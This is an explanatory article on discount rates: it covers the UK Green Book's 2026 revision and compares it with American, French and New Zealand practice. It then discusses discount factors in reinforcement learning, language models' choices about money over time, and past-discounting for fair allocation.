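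HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) is the British government's guide to assessing the costs, benefits and risks of proposals. The Treasury last updated it on 28 October 2026. Departments must follow it when they plan significant public spending, and they should also use it for new regulations. Its discount rates are real rates, meaning they come on top of inflation.

### How Britain arrived at 3.5%

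In 1967 the Treasury told nationalised industries to discount their investments at 8% a year, roughly what private companies expected to earn on low-risk projects. It raised the rate to 10% in 1969 and later applied it to all public investment. At 10%, £1 of benefit in 30 years is worth less than 6p today.

By 1980 the Treasury considered 5% the ideal discount rate, but departments normally used 7% to offset officials' tendency to overestimate benefits and underestimate costs. The extra two percentage points were a poor correction because they reduced the present value of a benefit arriving next year by 2% and one arriving in 30 years by 43%, although either forecast could be equally inflated. The Treasury dropped the extra points in 1982, and by the early 1990s the rate was 6%.

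In 2003 the Treasury stopped basing the rate on companies' returns and used the Ramsey rule instead, with an addition for risk:

r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The growth rate, g, was the average growth of consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. British officials write μ for η. L was an allowance for "catastrophic risk", which combined, in unspecified proportions, the risks of human extinction, individual death and a project becoming obsolete. If all of L had been a yearly chance of extinction, it would have been ten times Stern's figure.

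Britain was also the first country to adopt a declining discount rate, partly because future interest rates are uncertain. The rate was 3.5% for the first 30 years, 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% for years 76 to 125. Each rate applied only to the years in its band, so £1 in year 100 had a present value of 1/(1.035³⁰ × 1.03⁴⁵ × 1.025²⁵), or about 5.1p.

In 2018 the Treasury added a separate rate of 1.5% for health. Richer people get less from an extra pound, but the Treasury saw no reason to think they get less from an extra year of good health. It therefore dropped ηg, leaving 0.5% + 1%.

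### The 2026 review

HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025* found no conclusive evidence that the government's methods favour certain regions, but it recommended reviewing the discount rate so that large projects with long-term benefits are assessed fairly. The Treasury assigned this review to the economists Mark Freeman of the University of York and Ben Groom of the University of Exeter, who reported in June 2026. They recalculated each part of the formula, surveyed a wide range of interested people and consulted panels of academics.

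| | Old value | Plausible range | Recommended value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Elasticity of marginal utility, η | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption, g | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
| Adjustment for rare disasters | none | −1% to 0% | −0.5% |
| Rate before any addition for project risk | 2.5% | | 1.875% |

The rate is lower mainly as a precaution against disasters. Growth is half a point lower, but the higher η almost cancels this, so ηg falls only from 2% to 1.875%. The disaster adjustment lowers the rate by another half-point. The review left δ unchanged, so its recommendation of a lower rate doesn't depend on giving more weight to future people's wellbeing.

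The formula alone can't justify a rate as exact as 1.875%. Using the lowest plausible value for each input gives 0%, and using the highest gives 3.1%. Freeman and Groom therefore compared their result with other evidence. Inflation-protected British government bonds were yielding between 1.7% and 2.2% a year, and both the survey and foreign governments' guidance supported similar rates. They settled on 2% for risk-free benefits.

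The formula and the market agree partly because of when the review took place. For several years before it, real bond yields had been far below the Treasury's rate. Freeman and Groom attribute this to special factors such as the Bank of England's bond purchases, and they recommend an early review if real yields turn negative again for a sustained period.

Respondents to the survey favoured the Ramsey approach over one based on market returns and strongly supported rates that decline with time. Many expected growth to slow from 1.5% to 1% over the next century. They also thought an η of 1 was too low. The survey influenced several of the final numbers, but it measured the opinions of people who know or use discounting, so it adds little to earlier evidence about what the wider public wants.

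### One percentage point for risk

Freeman and Groom kept the extra 1% but justified it differently. Many public projects, such as new railways, do the most good when the economy is strong. This supports a higher discount rate, as it does for emissions cuts whose benefits are largest if people are rich.

Freeman and Groom consider the Arrow–Lind theorem hard to defend on the latest evidence. Under this older argument, a government can ignore this kind of risk because it spreads the risk over so many projects and people, but spreading doesn't help if most projects do badly at the same time. Their welfare model supports an addition of about 0.5%, compared with 1.9% based on financial markets and the roughly 1% suggested by survey respondents. They chose 1% as a judgment between these figures. Added to the 2% risk-free rate, it gives 3% for an ordinary project.

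Some projects are most valuable when everything else is going badly. Preparations for a pandemic may achieve little for decades and then save both lives and the economy, and measures against the largest terrorist attacks are similar. For these projects, Freeman and Groom recommend a rate of 1.5%, which they get by subtracting 0.5 percentage points from the risk-free rate instead of adding 1. The old rate for health was also 1.5%, but for a different reason. Departments would need the Treasury's permission to use the lower rate, which is sensible because almost any department could describe some of its work as insurance.

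The table shows what £1 of expected benefit is worth today under the old schedule and the two recommended ones. For ordinary projects, the recommended rate is 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. For disaster protection, it is 1.5%, 1% and 0.75% over the same periods.

| Years ahead | Old schedule | Recommended, ordinary projects | Recommended, disaster protection |
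|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 71p | 74p | 86p |
| 30 | 36p | 41p | 64p |
| 75 | 9.4p | 13.6p | 41p |
| 100 | 5.1p | 7.8p | 34p |
| 125 | 2.7p | 4.5p | 28p |

A lower yearly rate is a crude way to value insurance, because its effect depends on when a disaster happens and not on how bad it is. Suppose a disaster cuts consumption by 40%. With η = 1.25, an extra pound then does about 1.9 times as much good as before. But if the disaster comes in two years, using 1.5% instead of 3% raises the value of the protection by only 3%. Analysts could avoid this by giving more weight to benefits that arrive in a disaster and then discounting them at the risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom accept that this is a valid alternative in principle, though it requires more work and an estimate of how severe the disaster would be.

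### What the Treasury decided

In early September 2026 the Treasury announced that it would lower the discount rate as part of its plans to boost investment, according to Reuters' *Britain eases infrastructure approval rules to boost investment* (2026). The Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed a headline rate of 3% in the October Budget. The University of York (2026) reports that ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The government also promised to review the rate every five years. The previous growth figure had been in use for more than two decades, and by the end some departments were using one growth rate to forecast benefits and another to discount them.

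The change has a modest effect on most projects. It raises the value of a benefit ten years away by 5% and one thirty years away by 16%. If the government also follows the recommended schedule for later years, the value of a benefit a century away rises by 53%.

### A fixed budget

A lower discount rate makes almost every long-term project look better, but it doesn't give the government any more money. Suppose a department has £100 million and two possible projects, each costing the full amount. A road scheme would bring benefits of £150 million in year 5, and a flood barrier £450 million in year 40. The table gives the present value of these benefits.

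| | Old schedule | Recommended schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Road scheme | £126 million | £129 million |
| Flood barrier | £119 million | £145 million |

The department spends £100 million either way, but it builds the road under the old schedule and the barrier under the recommended one. Under either schedule, both projects are worth more than they cost, so the department was already turning down a worthwhile project for lack of money.

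The lower rate could still lead to more investment if ministers raise the budget because of the improved figures. But they would have to cut other spending, raise taxes or borrow, and comparing a road with a flood barrier doesn't show whether that would be worthwhile.

### Scarcity, inequality and health

People often ask for a special low discount rate for things they think the government undervalues, such as nature or poor regions. Freeman and Groom recommend using the rate only for time and risk, and counting everything else when estimating the benefits. The two methods can give almost the same answer. Suppose a wetland provides benefits worth £1 million a year today, and people will pay 1.5% more for them each year as they become richer and wetlands scarcer. In 30 years, the yearly benefit will be worth £1.56 million. Discounted at 3%, that is £644,000 today, almost the same as £1 million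 discounted at 1.5%.

Adjusting the benefits is clearer because officials can see and check the assumption. A special environmental rate would apply equally to wetlands that are becoming scarcer and to wetlands that aren't, and perhaps also to the cost of repairing their fences. Cowen and Parfit objected to a single rate for much the same reason. Neither method works for losses that nothing can replace, such as the extinction of a species. Freeman and Groom suggest that the Treasury could set a separate price for some of these losses, as it does for carbon emissions.

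Inequality is a reason to use welfare weights, which count an extra pound for more when it goes to someone poorer. The Treasury had been using an elasticity of 1.3 for these weights but 1 in the discount rate, so it treated inequality between people alive today as more important than inequality between generations. Freeman and Groom recommend 1.25 for both. At that value, an extra pound counts about 2.4 times as much (2^1.25) for someone with half another person's income.

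This approach depends on departments making the adjustments. A department that applies the 3% rate without them will undervalue the benefits that people wanted the special rates to protect. Departments use welfare weights inconsistently, and many of the academics and survey respondents thought the official guidance on these weights was underdeveloped. A 2021 Treasury review concluded that environmental scarcity should be reflected in the value of benefits, but the Treasury made no specific changes to environmental values afterwards.

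Freeman and Groom want departments to give health benefits a money value in each future year and discount them at the ordinary rate, instead of using the separate 1.5% rate. This could change the present value of health benefits substantially, depending on how quickly the value of health rises. The table shows the present value of a health benefit that comes in 30 years but would be worth £100 if it came today.

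| Method | Present value |
|---|---|
| Old health rate of 1.5% | £64 |
| 3%, with the value of health rising 2% a year | £75 |
| 3%, with the value of health rising 1.5% a year | £64 |
| 3%, with no rise in the value of health | £41 |

Freeman and Groom think a rise of about 2% is an acceptable default, but they want better evidence on how much more people pay for health as their incomes grow. Getting this wrong could easily matter more than the cut in the headline rate.

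Some health economists doubt that time preference for money applies to health. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a discussion from November 2026, one of them points out that people can't save or trade health. He suggests asking them to compare whole lives instead, such as ten years at 80% of full health against five years at full health followed by five at 30%. He thinks many people would accept slightly worse health now to be healthier later. But anyone who discounts health at less than about 20% a year would prefer the first life in this example, so choosing it doesn't show that someone has no time preference. The discussion also leaves open whether the Treasury's change will affect NICE, the body that recommends treatments for the National Health Service in England, because it's unclear what NICE bases its own rate on.

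### Nuclear waste and other very long projects

Britain's old nuclear sites will take more than a century to clean up, and the waste will remain dangerous for far longer. Lowering every rate in the recommended schedule by half a percentage point would raise the value of a benefit in year 125 by 84%. If the rate stayed at 2.25% after year 125, a leak certain to cause £1 billion of damage in year 300 would count as a loss of about £900,000 today, so an official who followed this figure would refuse to spend £1 million now to prevent it.

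From 2008, the Treasury told analysts of very long projects to calculate present values twice, once with the standard δ of 0.5% and once with a δ of zero. In 2018 it also told them to stop discounting after 125 years and to consider more broadly what a project would transfer between generations.

Freeman and Groom recommend dropping the second calculation. They argue that a present value should express the Treasury's single best view of social welfare, and that using two values for δ gives two views. For projects that affect several generations, they want analysts to show the undiscounted costs and benefits at each date, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Beyond 125 years, they would replace the discount rate with a direct comparison of how well off people would be with and without the project.

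Showing the undiscounted figures is an improvement. In the example, a minister would see £1 million now beside £1 billion in year 300 and would have to defend leaving the leak to later generations, much as critics of pure time preference have asked. But the minister would still need a way to weigh one sum against the other. An analyst who compares people's wellbeing directly faces the same question, because they still have to choose δ. If δ is 0.5% a year, wellbeing in year 300 counts for 22% as much as wellbeing today.

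Freeman and Groom list 0% and 0.5% as the two plausible values of δ, and these represent different moral views rather than the ends of a statistical range. With δ = 0, the recommended schedule would value £1 in year 100 at 12.7p instead of 7.8p. If the report omits that calculation, a minister will see only the lower figure and won't know how much it depends on a contested moral judgment.

Discounting also works badly for projects large enough to change the economy's growth. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, from the IFoA, the professional body for British actuaries, questions whether tools designed for small changes are adequate for projects meant to bring fundamental ones. For this reason, Freeman and Groom would analyse the largest and most complex projects individually and in detail. They would keep the 3% rate mainly for smaller projects, where such an analysis would cost more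 than it is worth.

### Other British rates

The British government also uses discount rates other than the Green Book's. In 2024, officials set the rate for personal injury compensation at 0.5%, based on what injured people could expect to earn by investing the money. Someone who will lose £20,000 a year for 30 years needs about £556,000 today if her investments earn 0.5%. If officials used a 3% rate, she would receive only £392,000 and run out of money early. For public sector pensions, the government uses a rate of 1.7% above inflation, based on the expected growth of the economy that will pay for them.

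These differences aren't necessarily inconsistent. A court has to work out how much money will replace a lost income, while a transport department has to decide whether a benefit is worth its cost to society. The right rate for the court depends on investment returns, regardless of anyone's moral views about the future.

### The United States

American governments have relied more on market returns. The main guidance for assessing federal regulations is Circular A-4, from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, and its 2003 version uses two discount rates. Agencies apply 7%, an estimate of the average pre-tax return on private investment, to rules that mainly reduce investment. They apply 3%, the average real return on long-term government debt over the previous 30 years, to rules that mainly reduce consumption. They normally report results at both rates.

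Discounting at 3% and at 7% often leads to opposite conclusions. If a rule costs $100 million now and brings $300 million of benefits in 30 years, those benefits are worth $124 million today at 3%, which is more than the cost, but only $39 million at 7%. A benefit a century away counts 45 times as much at 3% as at 7%. Reporting both results shows how much the conclusion depends on the rate, but officials can still stress whichever result supports the decision they prefer.

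The case for 7% is opportunity cost, as with the sea wall. But using 7% for a benefit 100 years away assumes that people would have reinvested all the returns for a century. The 7% rate also includes the extra return that private investors demand for taking risks, and a rule with safe benefits may not involve those risks.

In 2023 the Biden administration updated the calculation with newer bond yields, which lowered the 3% rate to 2%. It also dropped the 7% rate and added a declining schedule for the distant future. It preferred that agencies account for risk when estimating benefits, but related guidance on federal spending let them add an average of 1.1 percentage points to the rate instead. This gives 3.1%, close to Britain's new 3% rate, although the Americans started from bond yields and the British from the Ramsey rule.

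The revision lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version, so agencies are using 3% and 7% again. The 3% rate reflects only interest rates from the 1970s to 2003. The return to the old figures was part of a wider programme of deregulation and was not prompted by new evidence about growth or interest rates. A higher rate generally makes rules with early costs and late benefits harder to justify.

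### France and New Zealand

Other governments' rates vary just as widely. The table shows what a benefit of 100 in 30 years is worth today under several countries' rules.

| | Yearly rate | Value today of 100 in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2003 to 2026 | 3.5% | 36 |
| United Kingdom, new headline rate | 3% | 41 |
| United States, 2003 rules (now in force) | 3% and 7% | 41 and 13 |
| United States, 2023 rules (revoked) | 2% | 55 |
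| France | 3.2% | 39 |
| New Zealand | 2% and 8% | 55 and 10 |

France's rate is close to Britain's, but it combines a risk-free rate of 1.2% with an addition for risk that averages 2% and can vary by project. A risk-free benefit of 100 that arrives in 30 years is worth 70 today. With twice the average addition for risk, the rate is 5.2% and the same benefit is worth 22. Freeman and Groom think this approach has a strong theoretical basis, and many of the academics they consulted urged them to adopt it. They recommend it for Britain only in exceptional cases, because there is little good evidence on how closely the benefits of British public projects follow the economy. They also understand that departments in countries with project-specific rates often don't use them, even where doing so would lower their discount rates.

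New Zealand uses two discount rates. The 8% rate reflects the return on capital and is the same at every horizon. The 2% rate reflects time preference and falls to 1.5% after 30 years and 1% after a century. A benefit 30 years away is worth more than five times as much at 2% as at 8%, so the choice of rate can matter more than any estimate of the project's effects.

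## Experiments with artificial agents

Designers of learning agents often choose the discount factor γ for its effect on how well the agent learns, whereas a government's discount rate is partly a judgment about how much later benefits should count. Designers can also train the same agent with several values of γ and compare the results, but a government cannot test discount rates this way.

### Why designers discount

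In *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019), Naik, Shariff and colleagues note that discounting keeps the total reward finite in tasks with no natural end, such as routing internet traffic or controlling a data centre's temperature.

Discounting also makes it easier to learn from noisy experience. Suppose each reward includes independent noise with a variance of 1. The reward t steps ahead has a weight of γ^t, so its noise adds γ^(2t) to the variance of the discounted sum. The total variance is 1/(1−γ²), which is 5.3 at γ = 0.9, 50 at 0.99 and 500 at 0.999. The number of trials an agent needs to detect a given difference between two actions is roughly proportional to this variance, so the agent needs about 95 times as many trials at γ = 0.999 as at γ = 0.9.

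A lower discount factor γ also keeps errors from spreading as far. The estimate of a state's value builds on the estimate for the next state, and each update passes on only a fraction γ of any error. Reducing an error to 1% of its original size can take 44 rounds of updates at γ = 0.9 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999.

An agent that discounts the future heavily may neglect actions that bring rewards slowly, such as gathering information. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares two planning agents that can make observations before committing to a decision. One counts only expected reward, and the other also gives credit for reducing uncertainty. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9, the two behaved identically, making about six observations in a diagnosis task and two in a task with unknown payoffs. With γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent's success rate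 was 7 percentage points higher in the first task and 22 points higher in the second. Most of the change came between γ = 0.95 and 0.99, where the effective horizon grows from 20 to 100 steps.

Raising the discount factor γ can reverse an agent's choice more than once. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a fork where the agent goes left when γ is very low or very high, but goes right at values in between. This can happen if, for example, the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 5 after ten steps, while the right branch gives 4 after two steps. At γ = 0.3, the left branch is worth 1.0 and the right 0.4. At 0.8 the values are 1.5 and 2.6, and at 0.99 they are 5.5 and 3.9. An observer therefore couldn't tell whether the agent was patient just from seeing it go left.

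### A game that needs long plans

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks, to play Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. A game lasts about 45 minutes. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the game ran at 30 frames a second and the system acted on every fourth frame. Each step took 4/30 ≈ 0.133 seconds, so a game had about 20,000 steps.

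OpenAI (2018) reported that it had raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during training. The half-life formula, h = ln 2/(−ln γ), converts these factors into playing time:

- At γ = 0.998, h = 0.6931/0.002002 ≈ 346 steps, or about 46 seconds.
- At γ = 0.9997, h = 0.6931/0.00030005 ≈ 2,310 steps, or just over five minutes.

For comparison, the longest half-life in the paper that introduced OpenAI's training algorithm was half a second. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives an even higher discount factor of 1 − 1/6300 ≈ 0.99984, with a half-life of nearly ten minutes. With γ = 0.998, a reward at the end of a 20,000-step game has a weight of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ at the first step. The weight rises to 0.25% with γ = 0.9997 and 4% with γ = 0.99984. OpenAI also rewarded the agent for intermediate successes such as gathering resources, so it didn't have to learn from victories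 alone.

To test the effect of the discount factor γ, Berner and colleagues took a skilled agent with an effective horizon of three minutes and continued its training with different horizons. Agents with longer horizons won more games against the original, up to the longest horizons tested (6 to 12 minutes), but the gains shrank. In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions 2–0 under slightly restricted rules.

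OpenAI Five could learn long plans partly because it practiced so much. In 2018 it played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day. An agent with little experience may do better with a shorter horizon.

### Planning with a poor model

A designer can evaluate an agent with one discount factor and have it plan with another. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) showed that when agents have to estimate how their environment works from limited data, planning with a lower factor can give better results even when they are evaluated with the higher one.

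Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments, each with ten states and two actions, and judged every plan using a discount factor of γ = 0.99. The agents learned about each environment from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average never exceeded about 0.65. That is an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with 100 steps for the factor used to judge the plans.

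The explanation is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. If the rewards are known and γ = 0, the best plan is to take the action with the highest immediate reward in each state, wherever it leads. As γ rises, the best plan depends more on where actions lead, so more plans could turn out to be best. With ten states and two actions in each, there are 1,024 possible plans, and the researchers' theorem implies that at least 256 of them could be best once γ is high enough. An agent with little data can't reliably tell so many plans apart.

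Jiang and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the loss from planning with an estimated model. One part of the limit shrinks as the planning factor γ approaches the true one. The other part, which comes from errors in the model, grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)² and is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of observations. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore multiplies the second part by at least 100, and offsetting this would take at least 10,000 times as many observations.

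A designer can choose the planning factor by planning with part of the data and testing the plans on the rest. In the experiments, this method came close to the best fixed factor at every amount of data. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) replicated the finding that intermediate factors work best and that the best factor rises as the model improves. A low γ in an agent's software is therefore poor evidence that its designer cares little about later rewards.

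### Tasks that never end

Naik and colleagues object to discounting in tasks that continue forever. In one of their examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between an immediate reward of 1 and a reward of 2 after five steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth 2 × 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.66, so the agent always takes the immediate one. If both routes lead back to the choice after the same number of steps, the agent earns half as much as it could.

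Their main objection concerns agents that rely on neural networks or other approximations. In the standard theory, the best policy is the one with the highest discounted sum from every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate choice for each state, but a network that can't represent every policy may have to give up value in some states to gain it in others. One policy might be worth 10 from state A and 5 from state B, while another is worth 8 and 9. Neither is better from both states, so the definition doesn't determine which one the agent should learn.

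The designer could compare policies by their average value over states, but would then have to decide how much weight each state gets. Counting only the state where the agent starts gives too much importance to the beginning of an endless task. The obvious alternative is to weight states by how often the policy visits them in the long run, but then γ makes no difference:

1. If the agent starts in a random state with these long-run probabilities, its expected reward is the same at every step. Call it m.
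2. The expected discounted sum is m + γm + γ²m + … = m/(1−γ).
3. Every policy's m is divided by the same number, so the policy with the highest average reward comes first whatever γ is.

Naik and colleagues therefore recommend maximising the average reward directly. Raising γ towards 1 leads to the same policy in theory, but the designer doesn't know in advance how high γ must be, and many learning algorithms become unstable as it approaches 1. The objection doesn't apply to tasks that end, such as a game of Dota 2, or to algorithms that use discounting only as a means of maximising the average reward.

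Discounting has remained common despite this criticism. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes it as widespread but often unsuitable for continuing tasks. A factor close to 1 works best when the right action is clearly better than the alternatives. For example, an agent might earn 1 unit per step and lose 1 unit once by making a mistake. At γ = 0.999 the discounted sum is about 1,000, so the agent has to estimate values to within about 0.1% to notice the mistake. At γ = 0.9 the sum is about 10, so estimates within about 10% are enough.

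### Training language models

A language model's answer has a finite length, so its total reward is finite even without discounting. Developers commonly set the discount factor γ to 1 when they train a model by reinforcement learning. Often the only reward comes at the end, for example when a program checks the answer to a mathematics problem. With a factor of 0.999 per token (a word or part of a word), a reward of 1 for a correct answer would be discounted to 0.37 after 1,000 tokens and 0.14 after 2,000. Training would then favour the shorter answer, even if the longer one were twice as likely to be correct.

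A discount factor per token is also a poor measure of patience in the ordinary sense. An agent may produce only a few tokens during an hour spent waiting for a program's result, but thousands during a minute of hard thinking. A designer who wants an agent to finish its work quickly would have to discount by elapsed time instead.

Researchers have to test separately whether a language model would choose $100 now or $110 next year, because the γ used in training doesn't determine its choice and the model also learns from human writing, including financial advice and descriptions of impatient people.

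### Asking language models about money

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) tested language models released between May 2024 and November 2025. They told each model that it was choosing for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later, and asked it to explain its reasoning. They used 240 combinations of amount and delay and repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

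The table shows the sums they offered and where two imaginary choosers would switch to the later payment if both need $120 to wait a year.

| Delay | Later sums offered | Exponential chooser switches at | Hyperbolic chooser switches at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $100.10 to $105 | $101.53 | $101.67 |
| 6 months | $100.50 to $115 | $109.54 | $110.00 |
| 1 year | $101 to $120 | $120.00 | $120.00 |
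| 5 years | $111 to $250 | $248.83 | $200.00 |

The two are almost impossible to tell apart over delays of up to a year, so evidence about the shape of a model's discounting has to come mainly from longer delays.

Fish and colleagues estimated the yearly interest rate, between 0 and 20%, that best fitted each model's choices, and measured how closely the choices followed it. In a separate test, they checked whether the models correctly applied an interest rate they were given. Newer models generally did better on both measures. Over one year, for example, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose more patiently and more consistently than the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving the user one of 36 names made little difference to the choices at a one-month delay.

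*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found less orderly behaviour when models chose between a smaller sum today and about $25, $55 or $85 later. An agent that discounts should choose the later sum more often as the extra money increases, and less often as the delay gets longer. Most models didn't follow this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. The two studies used different amounts and prompts, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but they suggest that consistency on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

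*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and larger sums later, its choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve. The researchers calculated the discount at each delay from the amount at which the model switched to the later sum, as in experiments with people. They excluded models with inconsistent answers from the main analysis, so the result may not apply to language models in general. GPT-4o may have learned the pattern from human writing, or produced it through errors in valuing delayed sums, as people do in experiments.

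The wording of a prompt also affects language models' choices. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) compared models' choices under prompts that favoured either the present or the future. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later payments when the prompt favoured the future, but only partly adapted their choices to users' identities and locations. Models that handled these prompts correctly also favoured the future when choosing as AI decision-makers.

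A model that chooses $105 in a year over $100 now may be giving good financial advice rather than showing patience. It can make this choice by comparing the 5% return with typical interest rates, as a person who can borrow might. The model also has no rent to pay or other use for the money, so a question about its own $100 has no clear meaning.

These questions about money don't show whether a model that gives patient answers also acts patiently. Fish and colleagues looked for a similar link in another test, where models traded efficiency against equality. Models that favoured equality also showed more bias towards the US Democratic Party in other researchers' evaluations. They didn't run this check for patience, but they cite an experiment by Deng and others in which pairs of language models played Rubinstein's bargaining game and seemed to have "some kind of internal discount factors".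 This experiment comes closer to testing behaviour, though the analysis was preliminary.

Another of Fish and colleagues' tasks could be a better test of patience. A model buys supplies for 100 rounds and must learn by trial and error which products work best. Trying a new combination can mean a worse purchase now but better ones later, so a patient agent has more reason to try one. Newer reasoning models tried more combinations, but the instructions told them to explore thoroughly, so they may just have followed instructions better. Researchers could compare how much each model gives up early in such a task with its answers about money.

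*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) studies a model's internal activity as it chooses between present and future outcomes. The model must answer each question with a single token, so researchers can alter that activity and see whether the choice changes. This can identify what produces an answer about money, but it doesn't show whether the same mechanism guides the model's decisions over a week of work.

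### Why fair division needs a memory

An agent that divides things among several people has to consider the past as well as the future. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, compare two plans for delivering 80,000 vaccines to two countries over four months. The first plan sends 20,000 a month to country A for two months, then 20,000 a month to country B. The second sends each country 10,000 every month. Both countries end up with 40,000, but under the first plan B gets none for the first two months. Someone who checks only the final totals would consider the plans equally fair, while someone who checks every month would prefer the second.

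In the main example from Alamdari and colleagues, a server hands out 24 doughnuts one at a time to three children, who eat them immediately. The last doughnut should go to the child who has had only seven, but nothing in the room shows which child that is. A reward for fairness therefore isn't Markovian, because it depends on what happened earlier. Alamdari and colleagues add a memory to the state, in this case each child's count, so that ordinary learning methods work again. Pitis's method for combining the preferences of people who discount differently similarly stores an extra number for each objective.

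Alamdari and colleagues tested several kinds of memory in a simulated shop with five customers and 100 doughnuts. A doughnut given to a customer who was away from the counter was wasted. The fairness score was the sum, over all customers, of the logarithm of (doughnuts received + 1), so a customer's first doughnut raised it by 0.69 and the tenth by only 0.10. The researchers' method learned from each real step and also from what would have happened if the doughnut counts had been different. It produced fairer divisions than the other learning agents, both in the shop and in a simulation of bank loans to two groups.

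But a finite memory can't keep exact totals forever, because the totals have no upper limit. This matters little over 100 doughnuts but more in a task that runs for thousands of rounds.

### Forgetting old allocations

Kumar and Yeoh (2025), in *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, propose that the agent should gradually forget. After each round, it updates its memory of what a person has received:

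Z = γp·Z(previous) + u

Here u is what the person received in this round, and γp is a past-discount factor between 0 and 1. A benefit from k rounds ago is weighted by γp^k. The agent considers only the current round when γp = 0 and gives all rounds so far equal weight when γp = 1.

The memory can't grow beyond a fixed size. If nobody can receive more than u_max in one round, then

Z ≤ u_max·(1 + γp + γp² + …) = u_max/(1−γp).

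With u_max = 1 and γp = 0.9, a person's remembered total never exceeds 10, however long the task lasts. With full memory, it could reach 10,000 after 10,000 rounds. If the agent recorded totals for ten people to the nearest unit, it would have to handle roughly 10¹⁰ possible combinations with discounting and 10⁴⁰ with full memory.

Remembering averages instead of totals doesn't solve the problem. An average stays within fixed limits, but the agent also has to know how many rounds have passed to update it. After 10,000 rounds, a new allocation changes the average by only 1/10,000 of its difference from that average, so the agent gets almost no signal from its actions. With past-discounting, the newest round always has a weight of at least 1−γp in the average.

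Kumar and Yeoh simulated an agent that gave two items per round to two of ten people. Each person's benefit from an item varied randomly between 0 and 1, except that two advantaged people always got between 0.8 and 1. The agent's reward depended 90% on improvements in fairness and 10% on total benefit. Each version of the agent trained for a million rounds, in episodes of 100 to 10,000 rounds, and the researchers repeated every run ten times.

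The agent without memory learned to give nearly everything to the two advantaged people, for a total benefit of about 1.8 per round. The agent with full memory divided the items fairly in episodes of up to 500 rounds, but at 10,000 rounds it did no better than the agent without memory. Agents that discounted the past learned fair policies at every episode length. The best discount factor, γp, depended on the measure of fairness. A factor of 0.9 was enough when fairness meant the product of everyone's totals, which almost any allocation changes. When fairness meant the total of the worst-off person, fewer allocations affected the score, so the agent needed a longer memory (γp = 0.99).

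The experiment shows that full memory slows learning, but it doesn't show that full memory can't work. A million rounds contain 10,000 episodes of 100 rounds, but only 100 episodes of 10,000 rounds. Some of the weaker agents were still improving when training stopped, and Kumar and Yeoh accept that full memory might succeed with much more training. The agent could also store only the differences between people, as one of Alamdari and colleagues' agents did. The differences stay small as long as the division stays roughly equal.

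Kumar and Yeoh judged every agent by the true totals, with all rounds counting equally. Forgetting led to more equal results by this measure, just as Jiang and colleagues' agents did better by a long-horizon standard when they planned with a short horizon. In both cases, the lower factor is a tool for learning, and a designer can use it without believing that distant rounds matter less.

### Is it fair to forget?

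Kumar and Yeoh also defend forgetting as a principle, with the example of a latecomer. Suppose Alice is alone for ten rounds and receives one unit in each. Bob then joins, and each later unit goes to whoever has the lower remembered total. With full memory, Alice's total is 10 when Bob arrives. With γp = 0.9, her total is 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁹ = (1−0.9¹⁰)/0.1 ≈ 6.5, and it keeps shrinking while Bob catches up.

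| γp | Alice's remembered total when Bob joins | Units Bob gets before Alice gets another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.6 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |

With γp = 0.9, Bob gets five units in a row and the two then take turns, so Alice stays about five units ahead forever. Kumar and Yeoh suggest that full memory could be unfair to Alice, because she took nothing from Bob while he was away. This concern is reasonable, but it supports ignoring the rounds before Bob arrived rather than forgetting. If the agent started both totals at zero when he joined, Alice and Bob would take turns from the first round, whereas with γp = 0.9 Alice has to wait five rounds.

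Suppose instead that Bob was there from the start and the agent wrongly gave him nothing for ten rounds. The remembered totals are the same, so the agent still gives him only five units before they start taking turns, even though he now has a strong claim to all ten. No value of γp can distinguish the two cases, because the formula includes when people received things but not why others went without. Cowen and Parfit made a similar objection to discounting the future, arguing that a rate based on dates hides the considerations that matter.

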